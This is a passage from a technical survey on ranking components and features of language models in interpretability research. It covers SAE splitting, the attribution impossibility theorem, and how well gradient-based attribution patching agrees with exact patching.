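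An importance of 0 does not guarantee that a subcomponent is unimportant either. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful combinations among the supposedly unimportant subcomponents, 20 search steps produced a KL divergence of 0.83 and 320 steps produced 40.2, a drastic change in the output. Keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level the original model reached after 12% of its pretraining compute. Bushnaq and colleagues also doubt that there must be a single correct decomposition. They think it quite possible that there is a whole space of equally good ones, which would again leave it unclear what to rank.

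### Ways to rank without agreement

One reply is to rank groups. If one ablates F1, F2 and F3 together, their joint score is 0.9 again, and G returns to second place. Leask and colleagues' method supplies such groups, because it links features in a small and a large dictionary whose directions are similar. For a concept like the weekdays, one can remove a whole subspace:

$$h' = h - QQ^\top h,$$

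where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span it. The result is the same whichever axes one chooses within the subspace.

Scoring groups requires deciding where each group ends. Leask and colleagues used a similarity threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma, chosen after looking at the data, and a different threshold would merge or separate groups. Larger groups also tend to score higher because ablating them removes more of the activation, and ablating a subspace that fills the whole activation space removes everything. Some features fit more than one group. "Einstein" could go with the scientists or with the Germans, and if it goes with both, its effect counts twice.

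Another reply is to choose a dictionary and report its size, layer and sparsity along with the ranking. This is close to Leask and colleagues' own advice, and it is enough if the goal is practical. If ablating the top feature removes an unwanted behaviour, it doesn't matter much that another dictionary would have divided the behaviour differently. But this reply gives up the claim that the ranking describes the model alone. Researchers can't compare ranks across different dictionaries, and even at one size, retraining from another seed gives a partly different dictionary. Within a single dictionary, some concepts are split or absorbed and others aren't, so the listed features are not equally fine-grained.

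Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, try to keep several levels of detail at once. They order the features and train the first few hundred, for example, to reconstruct the activation without the rest, then a larger set that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. In simplified form, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \Bigl\lVert x - b_{\mathrm{dec}} - \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\, d_i \Bigr\rVert^2 + \text{sparsity penalty},$$

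where $M$ is the set of dictionary sizes. This discourages absorption. If "starts with S" is in the smallest set and "short" is not, the smallest set reconstructs the word "short" badly unless "starts with S" fires on it.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared the two designs on artificial data with parent and child concepts. In the standard SAE, the parent's feature was inactive whenever a child was present, and the Matryoshka SAE avoided this. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that on SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs, the method substantially reduced splitting, absorption and the combining of features in Gemma 2 2B, with competitive reconstruction. It also notes that another training run or sparsity level is not guaranteed to produce the same high-value features, and that the extra reconstruction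 targets add compute. The full dictionary contains both F and its narrower versions, which can be active on the same prompt, so one has to either rank each level separately or accept a ranking that mixes broad and narrow features.

The remaining reply is to go back to ranking attention heads and MLP blocks. No training run or threshold determines what counts as a head, so two research groups that study GPT-2 small will rank the same 144. The problem of F and G still arises, but in a milder form. Suppose the twelve heads in one block contribute 0.1 each, while in another block only one head contributes, and it contributes 0.5. The first block ranks above the second, but each of its heads ranks below that one head. The architecture allows only a few choices of unit, though, and a study can report the rankings for all of them.

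The drawback of ranking heads is that a head's rank doesn't show what the head does, and a function may be spread across several heads. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, one head in layer 1 attends mostly to the previous token, so a ranking of heads would naturally credit that function to it. They traced the behaviour to a pair of subcomponents with weight in every head of the layer. When they removed the pair's contribution, attention to recent tokens collapsed in all the heads that had shown it, including several that nobody would have labelled previous-token heads.

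## The argument that no complete ranking can be both faithful and stable

Ranking attention heads avoids the dispute over what counts as a feature, but a recent argument casts doubt on rankings even when everyone agrees on what to rank. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, though people usually expect all three. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, and it concerns feature importance in the older sense, the ranking of a predictor's inputs.

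### The theorem and its proof

Suppose someone trains many models on the same data from different random seeds. Let $\varphi_j(f) \ge 0$ be the importance of input $j$ in model $f$, for example the average size of its score under SHAP, a widely used method that scores inputs by Shapley values. A ranking is a relation $\succ$, where $j \succ k$ means that $j$ ranks above $k$. Caraker and colleagues define three properties:

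- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one input above another every time that model gives the first a higher score. In symbols, $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$ implies $j \succ k$.
- It is stable if it stays the same whichever of the trained models one looks at.
- It is complete if, for every pair of inputs, either $j \succ k$ or $k \succ j$, which leaves no room for ties.

Their premise is the Rashomon property. The name goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who used "Rashomon effect" for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The property holds if, for any two inputs $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, there are models $f$ and $f'$ with

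$$\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f) \quad\text{and}\quad \varphi_k(f') > \varphi_j(f') .$$

The proof is short:

1. Take such a pair and its two models, and suppose that some ranking is faithful to every model, stable and complete.
2. By completeness, one input ranks above the other. Say $j \succ k$ (in the opposite case, exchange the roles of $f$ and $f'$).
3. By stability, $j \succ k$ also holds for $f'$.
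4. But $\varphi_k(f') > \varphi_j(f')$, so faithfulness to $f'$ requires $k \succ j$. A ranking cannot put each input above the other, so no such ranking exists.

Under the definition above, the theorem doesn't need completeness. Faithfulness to $f$ requires $j \succ k$ and faithfulness to $f'$ requires $k \succ j$, so a stable ranking can't be faithful to both, even if it allows ties. Ties avoid the contradiction only if "faithful" has the weaker meaning that the ranking never reverses a model's order. Caraker and colleagues use this weaker meaning later, when they count a tie as no disagreement. Under that meaning, the theorem needs all three properties.

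They describe the proof as deliberately simple and checked it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from the premise, but not that the premise holds for a given kind of model, which is where the argument could fail.

### When good models disagree

The property as defined requires only that two models with opposite orders exist, and one of them could be a bad model. Caraker and colleagues use symmetry to get two equally good ones. Suppose that swapping inputs $j$ and $k$ leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and that model $f$ relies more on $j$. Swapping the two inputs before feeding them to $f$ gives a model with the same expected loss that relies more on $k$. If the training procedure favours neither input, each order comes up half the time. This last step assumes that exact ties never occur, which they argue only informally.

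Real inputs are rarely this symmetric, and the experiments show that a high correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models, each made of many small decision trees, on a breast cancer dataset. The perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98, and their order in the importance ranking changed between models 48% of the time. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but differed clearly in importance, and it changed order only 2% of the time. In a loan dataset, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable.

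In a survey of 77 public datasets, 52 had at least one correlated pair of inputs whose order flipped in more than 10% of 20 retrained models. Some of the instability in the breast cancer experiment arose because each seed also had its own test set. Using the same test set for every seed reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102 out of 435. Even so, the premise is well supported for inputs that are both correlated and similar in importance.

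### Averaging over models and reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues propose training $M$ models independently and ranking inputs by their average score,

$$\bar\varphi_j = \frac1M \sum_{i=1}^{M} \varphi_j(f_i) .$$

Inputs that are equally important in expectation end up with nearly equal averages, and one reports them as tied. For other pairs, let $\Delta$ be the true gap in average importance and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, across models, of the difference between the two scores. If these differences are roughly normal, the chance that the average puts the pair in the wrong order is

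$$P(\text{wrong order}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta \sqrt M}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Keeping this at 5% or less requires $\Delta\sqrt M/\sigma \ge 1.645$, and since $1.645^2 \approx 2.71$,

$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} .$$

With a true gap of 0.1 and a spread of 0.2, this gives $2.71 \times 0.04/0.01 = 10.84$, so 11 models are enough to reduce the chance of a wrong order to about 5%. A single model would get the order wrong 31% of the time. A gap of 0.05 would require 44 models, and if the gap were zero, no number of models would be enough.

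Averages over a finite number of models are almost never exactly equal, so a ranking that allows ties needs a rule for declaring them. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference by its standard error and report a tie if the result is below 1.96. Separating a pair with this test takes more models than the sample-size formula gives. In the example, 11 models give a typical value of 1.66, so the test would usually report a tie even though the averages are in the right order 95% of the time. With 16 models, the typical value is 2.0 and the test separates the pair about half the time.

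One of their checks of the formula is weaker than it looks because it used a pool of only 50 models. For the perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, $\Delta/\sigma$ was about 0.15, so the formula calls for about 120 models. The order flipped in 30% of comparisons between averages of 25 models and in none between averages of 50. But unless the researchers drew models with replacement, every average of 50 included the whole pool, so the order could not have flipped.

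The method uses ordinary statistics. A companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), found that plain averaging over seeds gives most of the benefit, which comes from the models being independent.

An average over models describes what a training procedure tends to produce, which may differ from what any one model does. For someone debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's own scores with a warning about instability. Most research on internal units likewise tries to explain a particular model.

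### If the language model is retrained

The theorem assumes that input $j$ is the same thing in every model. This is true of an input such as income, but head 7 in layer 5 has no fixed counterpart in another training run. If one swaps two heads of the same layer, along with their weights, the model computes the same function and the two scores change places. So the Rashomon property holds for any two heads in a layer with different scores, even if one is essential and the other useless. The theorem therefore applies, but it only rules out a stable ranking of head numbers, which would not be useful anyway. The same goes for neurons in an MLP block.

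A more useful comparison would match units by what they do, such as the name-mover heads of two models, and test whether the matched units keep their order. That is an empirical question, and some units may have no match. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that another training run could produce an equally valid model with an entirely different internal decomposition. It proposes fixing a library of concepts before training and making every model compute its output through them. The concepts then have the same names in every run, as with income, so their rankings can be compared. The rankings could still differ, because the parameters differ between runs and two concepts could trade places.

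Caraker and colleagues ran one experiment on a language model, DistilBERT, which is small and trained to fill in missing words. They scored each token of a sentence by the average attention it received across all heads and layers, so they ranked input tokens, not internal units. They first made 10 variants of the model by adding random noise to the attention weights, then compared neighbouring tokens in 10 sentences. Of 59 pairs, 88% had a flip rate above 10%, and the mean rank correlation between variants was 0.637. They then fine-tuned the model five times, with different random seeds, on 2,000 movie-review sentences. Only 14.5% of pairs were unstable, and the rank correlation was 0.956. The share of unstable pairs was the same after three passes through the data as after one.

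The fine-tuning result is more relevant, because the description of the noise experiment gives no accuracy for the noisy variants, which may not be equally good models. It shows fairly stable rankings, especially given that one dissenting model out of five is enough to put a pair above the 10% threshold. But all five models started from the same pretrained weights, so they may agree more than separately pretrained models would. Attention received also doesn't measure effect on the output. Caraker and colleagues call the result preliminary and say that a formal extension to transformers would need different axioms and definitions.

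Averaging across pretraining runs is not a practical remedy. Eleven runs would be very expensive for a large model, and the average would not describe the model that people use.

### If only the dictionary is retrained

Researchers can also keep the language model fixed and train a new SAE on it from another seed. The dictionary then plays the role of $f$. Feature numbers are as arbitrary as head numbers, so researchers first have to match features across dictionaries, usually by how similar their directions are.

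After matching, the theorem can apply in a meaningful way, because dictionaries can split concepts differently. Take the features F and G from the splitting example, with effects of 0.9 and 0.5. Suppose one seed leaves F whole and splits G into three features, each active on a third of the prompts, while another seed splits F and leaves G whole:

| Dictionary | Average effect of F or its closest match | Average effect of G or its closest match | Higher rank |
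| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed 1, G split | 0.9 | 0.17 | F |
| Seed 2, F split | 0.3 | 0.5 | G |

If both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well with equally few features, the premise holds and no single order of F and G matches both. The proof needs only one such pair to rule out a complete ranking that is both faithful and stable, so it doesn't show how much of the ranking is affected. That depends on how many pairs change order between seeds, which researchers have to measure.

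Training 11 dictionaries is far more feasible than training 11 language models, but averaging is harder when a feature has no match in some of the dictionaries. A feature with an effect of 0.4 that appears in five of 11 dictionaries averages 0.18 if its absence counts as zero and 0.4 if the average includes only those five. The sample-size formula assumes that every item has a score in every model, so it doesn't help in choosing between these averages.

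The conflict can also be avoided in a way that isn't possible for retrained predictors. Both dictionaries describe the same language model, and subtracting a feature's contribution from the activations has one definite effect on the metric, whichever dictionary the feature came from, so one can rank the features of all the dictionaries in a single list by ablation. The conflict arises only if F in one dictionary and its closest match in another count as the same item. The combined list will contain many near-duplicates, though, and a concept will take up more places in it the more dictionaries it appears in.

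### If nothing is retrained

Most studies in mechanistic interpretability score the units of one trained model, with one dictionary if they use features. The proof requires a second model $f'$, so it does not apply to these studies. Sorting their single set of scores gives a ranking that is faithful, trivially stable and, apart from exact ties, complete. Caraker and colleagues accept this, noting that a fixed pipeline with a fixed seed produces a reproducible ranking. The theorem therefore does not count against a ranking of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small.

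Such a ranking can still vary if its scores are estimated from a random sample, for instance of prompts or of subsets for Shapley values, because another sample may change the order. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Provably Stable Rankings with SHAP and LIME*, address this problem for input scores with a statistical check of how many ranks are stable under repeated sampling. More sampling reduces this error but would not resolve a real disagreement between two models.

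The proof also works if $f$ and $f'$ stand for two prompts instead of two models. If two prompts order one pair of units differently, no complete ranking can agree with both. This is less of a problem, since nobody expects an average over prompts to match every prompt. It becomes a concern if the prompts of one supposed task use different mechanisms, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found for variants of the same task. The same proof applies to two kinds of ablation or two metrics.

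A fixed network can also have several equally good explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that multiple circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) cites such findings as a challenge to the idea of a single canonical decomposition. In the earlier example of $\max(a, b)$, single ablation correctly ranks the two units as tied, but anyone who wants the smallest circuit must choose one arbitrarily.

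### Earlier limits on attribution

Some older results do apply to a single trained model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Complete here means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, which is not the meaning used above. Linear means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. The paper proves that, for moderately rich classes of models, using these scores to infer how a model behaves can be no better than random guessing.

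A model with one input shows how this can happen. Let the baseline be 0, the actual input 1, and compare

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2 .$$

Both functions go from 0 to 1, so a complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both cases. But if the input rises slightly to 1.1, $f$ rises to 1.1 and $g$ falls to 0.88. The gradient at 1 does distinguish the two functions, since it is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$. The same applies to an internal unit. Integrated gradients along its activation correctly estimate the effect of replacing the whole activation, but using that score to predict the effect of a slight increase, as in steering, could give the wrong direction. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding what question one wants answered and then testing it directly with repeated runs of the model.

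Caraker and colleagues mistakenly describe this result as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both. The two theorems also limit different things, one the order of scores across models and the other what one can infer from a score about a single model.

Two further results, like the proposal to report ties, support alternatives to a single list of individual scores. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring inputs one at a time can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that scoring groups avoids the problem. Fokkema et al. (2023) prove that no single attribution method can always help people see what to change about an input to get a different decision and also give similar scores to similar inputs. One workaround they discuss is to return a set of several attributions.

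### When a partial order is enough

A ranking that leaves some pairs undecided is a partial order. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, argue for using one instead of an average. They keep only the statements on which all good models (those with a loss below a chosen tolerance) agree, and treat every other pair as incomparable.

Their example has four inputs. The first two are correlated and play identical roles in the target function, and the fourth has no effect. They trained five small neural networks with similar errors and computed SHAP scores at one point. The average model gave the second input 4.65 and the first 3.90, a difference that the symmetric target function doesn't justify. Four networks also ranked the second input above the first, but the fifth, which had the second-lowest error, ranked the first higher. All five ranked the first two inputs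 above the third, and the third above the fourth. The partial order keeps the relations shared by all five networks and leaves the first two inputs incomparable.

Laberge and colleagues prove that every relation in their partial order also appears in the averaged rankings, so the method drops doubtful statements without adding new ones. It is stricter than averaging because one model that orders two features differently removes the relation between them. A looser tolerance admits more models and leaves fewer relations. They can compute agreement over all good models only for some simpler model classes, such as linear models and random forests. With SAEs, researchers would have to use a sample of trained dictionaries, which can miss disagreements.

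For most uses of a ranking of internal units, a partial order works almost as well as a complete one. Suppose researchers want the top 100 features for a circuit. In every dictionary, 90 features rank above all others, while another 20 trade places around the cutoff. The researchers can keep all 110, or keep the 90 and test the other 20 by exact ablation. The order among the 90 doesn't affect which features belong in the circuit. A partial order cannot support the claim that one feature is the main cause of a behaviour if another is tied with it, but researchers can ablate the two together and report their joint effect.

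## Do gradient scores order units as interventions do?

Researchers can rank the same units on the same prompts in one model either by measuring the effect of patching each unit or by estimating that effect from gradients. The ranking changes only if the estimates are off by different factors for different units. If every estimate were half the true effect, the ranking would be the same.

### A weak correlation between the two scores

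Syed and colleagues compared attribution patching scores with exact patching scores on the docstring task, where the model was small enough to patch every edge. The attribution scores explained only 27% of the variation in the exact scores ($R^2 = 0.27$, a correlation of about 0.52). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, and they took this to mean that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are.

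The slope doesn't support that reading. If the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, its slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations, so that ratio is 0.531/0.52, or about 1.02. The two sets of scores therefore vary by nearly the same amount, and the line is shallow mainly because the points are scattered.

Their explanation for the largest errors is more convincing. They took an outlying edge and gradually moved its activation from the clean value to the corrupted one. The metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope overstated the total change. The other outliers they checked followed the same pattern. Unit A from the earlier example has a curve that starts flat, so the gradient understates its effect. A list that contains both kinds of curve will rank some units too high and others too low.

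Despite this, the scores separated the edges of a known circuit from the rest well. On the IOI task, only six edges outside the hand-made circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

### Important units that a gradient misses

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared the rankings themselves on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They treated each neuron at each token position as a separate unit, and did the same for each attention head's query, key, value and output. (A head compares the query at one position with the keys at others to decide how much to attend to each, then copies their values.) Counted this way, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron units on a 1,024-token prompt.

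They assumed that researchers would test the units with the highest estimates by exact patching, and asked how many forward passes it would take to find the $K$ units with the largest true effects. They also found two common reasons why units are underrated, which is the error that adds the most to this count.

The first is saturated attention. A head's attention weights come from a softmax, so if only one key changes, the weight on that key is a sigmoid function of its match with the query. Suppose the match is 6, so the weight is 0.998 and the slope is only 0.0025. If patching lowers the match to 0, the weight falls to 0.5. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.015, but the true fall is 0.498, more than thirty times as large.

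The repair is to compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only from there on:

$$\hat s = (\alpha_{\text{patched}} - \alpha)^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial \alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ holds the head's attention weights and $m$ is the metric. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. On a prompt that asks Pythia-12B for the country of a city, plain attribution patching gave low ranks to many important queries and keys, and this repair moved most of them up.

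The other reason is cancellation. Suppose a unit directly raises the metric by 1.00 and a later layer responds by lowering it by 0.90, as in self-repair, so the true effect is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the later layer's response by only 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, computes the estimate once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. The score is the sum of the absolute estimates divided by $L-1$:

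$$\hat S_u = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \bigl|\hat s_u^{(\ell)}\bigr| .$$

In a 24-layer model, blocking the layer that responds gives 1.00 for the example unit, blocking the unit's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.01. These sum to 1.22, and dividing by 23 gives a score of 0.053. This is half the true effect but five times the original estimate, which may be enough to get the unit tested. Computing the score takes up to $L$ backward passes.

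The evidence that cancellation caused the errors is good but incomplete. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three badly underrated neurons. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if cancellation was the cause, but the third had no direct effect.

Kramár and colleagues found the top units with far fewer forward passes using plain attribution patching than using the alternatives they tried, such as patching random subsets or blocks of units. The two repairs together, which they call AtP\*, usually improved on it. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so the errors it causes matter less in an average over many prompts. For averages, they recommend the attention repair for attention units and no repair for neurons. They judged the estimates only by rank and didn't report how close the estimated effects were to the true ones.

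### A test for what is still missing

A shortlist can still omit an important unit, and Kramár and colleagues devised a test that limits how important it can be:

1. Choose each unit with a small probability $p$, patch all the chosen units together and record the effect. Repeat this with new random subsets.
2. For each unit, take the average effect of the subsets that contain it and subtract the average effect of those that don't. If effects roughly add up, the difference is the unit's own effect.
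3. For the units outside the shortlist, find the smallest threshold $\theta$ at which a statistical test rejects, for every one of them, the hypothesis that its effect is $\theta$ or more.

The result is an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any missed unit. Its main weakness is that it assumes effects add up. If $y = \max(a,b)$ and both units are at 1, patching $a$ to 0 has no effect alone, but the estimate from step 2 is $p$, the chance that the same subset contains $b$. If $y = \min(a,b)$, the true effect is 1 and the estimate is $1-p$. The bias is small as long as $p$ is small. Each subset can use a new prompt, so the test takes relatively little compute when averaging over many prompts, which is when exact patching takes the most.

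### Curvature in the later network

AtP\* recomputes one nonlinear step and uses the gradient for everything after it. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error arises in the rest of the network. In the Taylor expansion given earlier, the leading error is $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in a unit's activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which captures the curvature of the whole later network. For an MLP neuron, the second derivative of its own activation function is easy to compute but is a poor substitute for $H$. In three model families, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times as large as this local value and nearly uncorrelated with it ($r = 0.04$). Correcting with the local value produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

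Repairing one step can still help. In their own reimplementation, AtP\* reduced the error on the attention heads of Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.9%, and their correction reduced it to 1.0%.

The correction adds the missing quadratic term. Writing out $H$ would take far too much memory, but computing it isn't necessary. One backpropagates once to get the gradient $g$, then backpropagates again through the number $g \cdot \delta$, which gives the product $H\delta$. The corrected score is

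$$\hat s_u^{\,\mathrm{HVP}} = g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta\cdot(H\delta),$$

where HVP stands for Hessian-vector product. This repairs the example of A and B, whose effects along the path are $t^2$ and $0.5t$. At $t = 0$, A has slope 0 and second derivative 2, so its corrected score is $0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = 1$. B has no curvature and stays at 0.5. Both scores are now exact, and A ranks first again.

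A unit with effect $t^3$ would still score 0, because its slope and second derivative are both zero at the start. For such cases, Zhang and Wang divide the path into $K$ steps and apply the correction at each. The error for $t^3$ is then exactly $1/K^2$, so two steps give a score of 0.75 and five give 0.96.

The table shows their main measure of error for four of the 14 model-task combinations they tested. This measure is the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

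| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |

The correction works well where the curves are smooth. On Pythia-410M, the patch is so large that one step overshoots. On factual completion, an error of about 41% remains even with integrated gradients, which should closely approximate the exact effect on a smooth curve. Either the curves on this task bend very sharply or the estimates differ from the exact measurements in some other way.

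### Smaller errors, nearly the same order

Zhang and Wang averaged each head's absolute score over prompts and compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Attribution patching's $\tau$ ranged from 0.35 (IOI on Pythia-410M) to 0.72 (factual completion on Gemma-2-2B), so it ordered 68% to 86% of pairs correctly. The one-step correction improved the scores but changed $\tau$ by at most 0.015. This may be because most heads have effects close to zero, so tiny errors are enough to change their order.

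Correcting a single head's score can change which heads appear at the top of the ranking. In GPT-2 small, head 11 of layer 4 detects repeated names as part of the known IOI circuit. Its true effect was 0.765, which ranks it 7th of 144 heads. Attribution patching scored it 0.174 and ranked it 27th, and the correction raised its score to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. This was the only head in the true top 20 that attribution patching left out of its own top 20, and the corrected top 20 contained all 20.

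The agreement is worse on single prompts. The next table gives the average share of the truly most important heads that attribution patching also ranked at the top.

| Model | Task | Top-5 overlap | Top-10 overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | IOI | 87% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IOI | 78% | 86% |
| Pythia-410M | IOI | 82% | 70% |
| Pythia-410M | Greater-Than | 74% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Factual completion | 47% | 49% |
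| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual completion | 46% | 40% |
| Pythia-410M | Factual completion | 31% | 30% |

On factual completion, most of the five heads that a gradient ranks highest on a prompt are not among the five that interventions rank highest. The task may not be the only cause. The contrasting prompt for IOI swaps names, while those for factual completion and Greater-Than (naming a later year) replace one token with a random one from the vocabulary, which could push the model much further from its normal state. For Greater-Than on GPT-2 small, a five-step correction raised the top-5 overlap from 70% to 83%, while ten-step integrated gradients raised it to 73%.

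Single SAE features gave much better agreement. For about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2 small, attribution patching and exact patching on IOI had a correlation of at least 0.9996. Removing one feature usually changes the activation only a little, so the linear estimate tends to be more accurate. A few large effects can dominate an ordinary correlation, so this figure is stronger evidence of agreement on the top features than on the order further down. It also comes from one task on a small model.

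### Deciding which estimates to distrust

Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the quadratic term relative to the first estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat s_u|} .$$

A value near zero means the estimate is probably sound, and a value near 1 means the omitted curvature is as large as the estimate. The misranked head in GPT-2 small had a value of 1.32. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the units whose error exceeded 50%, but it flagged 40% of all units, and only 36% of those had an error that large.

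One proposal is to screen all units with attribution patching, flag those with a high $\tilde R$ and correct only those. But the numerator of $\tilde R$ is twice the one-step correction, so calculating the score already gives that correction. The score is useful for choosing which units should get a multi-step correction or an exact patch.

The claim that the method scales to large models also needs care. Zhang and Wang count the cost as two backward passes per head in one place, and in another as two per prompt for all heads together. The two versions don't compute the same thing. If all units move together, the product returns for unit $i$

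$$\tfrac12\,\delta_i^\top \sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j ,$$

which includes its interactions with every other unit $j$, much as the blended prompts of EAP-IG do. A correction for isolated effects needs a separate product for each unit. By the per-head count, five correction steps take as many backward passes as ten steps of integrated gradients, yet the paper calls only the latter infeasible for Llama-3.1-8B.

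### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

Exact patching can also show how the estimates go wrong. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's error in a GPT-2 example. Many components' errors had the same sign on a single prompt, and the same components were wrong in similar ways across many prompts.

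Their method for a single prompt, Guided-AP, uses a budget of 256 exact measurements per MLP layer:

1. Estimate the effect of every neuron with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups and patch a few neurons from each group exactly.
3. Take the median difference between exact and estimated effects in this sample and add it to the estimates of all unmeasured neurons.
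4. Spend the rest of the budget on exact patches of the neurons with the largest estimates.

On three tasks in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same running time for exact patches alone. The sample has to be representative. Calculating the median from the neurons with the largest estimates instead raised the error in eight of nine settings.

For a ranking, the gain is smaller than these figures suggest, because adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate can change their order by absolute size but not their signed order. For example, a shift of 0.015 turns estimates of 0.03, 0.01 and −0.02 into 0.045, 0.025 and −0.005, which reverses the order of the last two by absolute size. In the experiments, Guided-AP and exact patching of the largest estimates both found nearly all of the ten strongest neurons. Since a Gemma-2-9B layer has 14,336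 neurons, attribution patching had placed almost all of the ten within roughly the top 2%. This is good evidence for using gradients as a first screen, but it doesn't show that they rank the ten correctly.

With many prompts from one task, Zhang and colleagues could correct each component separately. They measured some attention heads exactly on calibration prompts, then added each head's average error to its average estimate on new prompts. For factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with no exact measurements on the new prompts. Measuring some heads on a few prompts and using those exact averages instead of the estimates gave 6 to 15 times as much error.

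The correction can also increase the error of the averages, as it did by 52% for IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers had measured only heads with large estimates, which may not be typical, so the correction could be wrong. An added constant helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. For subject-verb agreement, they found no clear gain. None of the corrections to the averages clearly improved the recall of the ten most important heads, even where the error fell by three quarters.

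Choosing which components to measure depends on the size of the error, regardless of its direction. A head whose error is +0.5 on half of the prompts and −0.5 on the rest needs no correction to its average, but it is one of the best candidates for an exact patch on any single prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore fit one model for the direction of the error and another for its size.

### Features that switch on or off

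Gradient scores for learned features have an additional source of error when researchers estimate how one feature affects the features of an SAE at the next layer, as they do for the edges of an attribution graph. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ features with the largest encoder scores (their values before the selection). An intervention may replace one of these features with another, but the gradient describes only small changes in the features that are already on.

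Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs on the small Pythia models, each pair covering two neighbouring layers. Setting one active feature to zero changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in the next layer's activations.

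An example with $k = 2$ shows why the effect is so large. Suppose four features have encoder scores of 5, 3, 2.9 and 1, and an intervention lowers the second score by 0.2, to 2.8. The third feature then replaces the second in the top two, so the second's activation falls from 3 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 2.9. The usual graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts that the second falls by 0.2 and the third doesn't change.

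Li defines a feature's margin as the distance its score must move before the selection changes. In the example, the second feature's margin is 0.1. The proposed margin graph uses the same gradients as the usual graph, but adds the predicted change to every encoder score, including those of inactive features. It then selects the top $k$ again. The result is exact if the layer in between responds linearly to the intervention.

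Li compared the graphs by the median error in the predicted feature activations, relative to the size of the true change. A perfect prediction has an error of 0, and predicting no change gives an error of 1.

| SAEs at layers 3 and 4 | Intervention on one feature | Usual graph | Margin graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK, Pythia-70M | Set to zero | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| TopK, Pythia-70M | Halve | 0.702 | 0.042 |
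| TopK, Pythia-70M | Reduce by 10% | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| ReLU, Pythia-70M (deduplicated data) | Set to zero | 0.075 | 0.022 |

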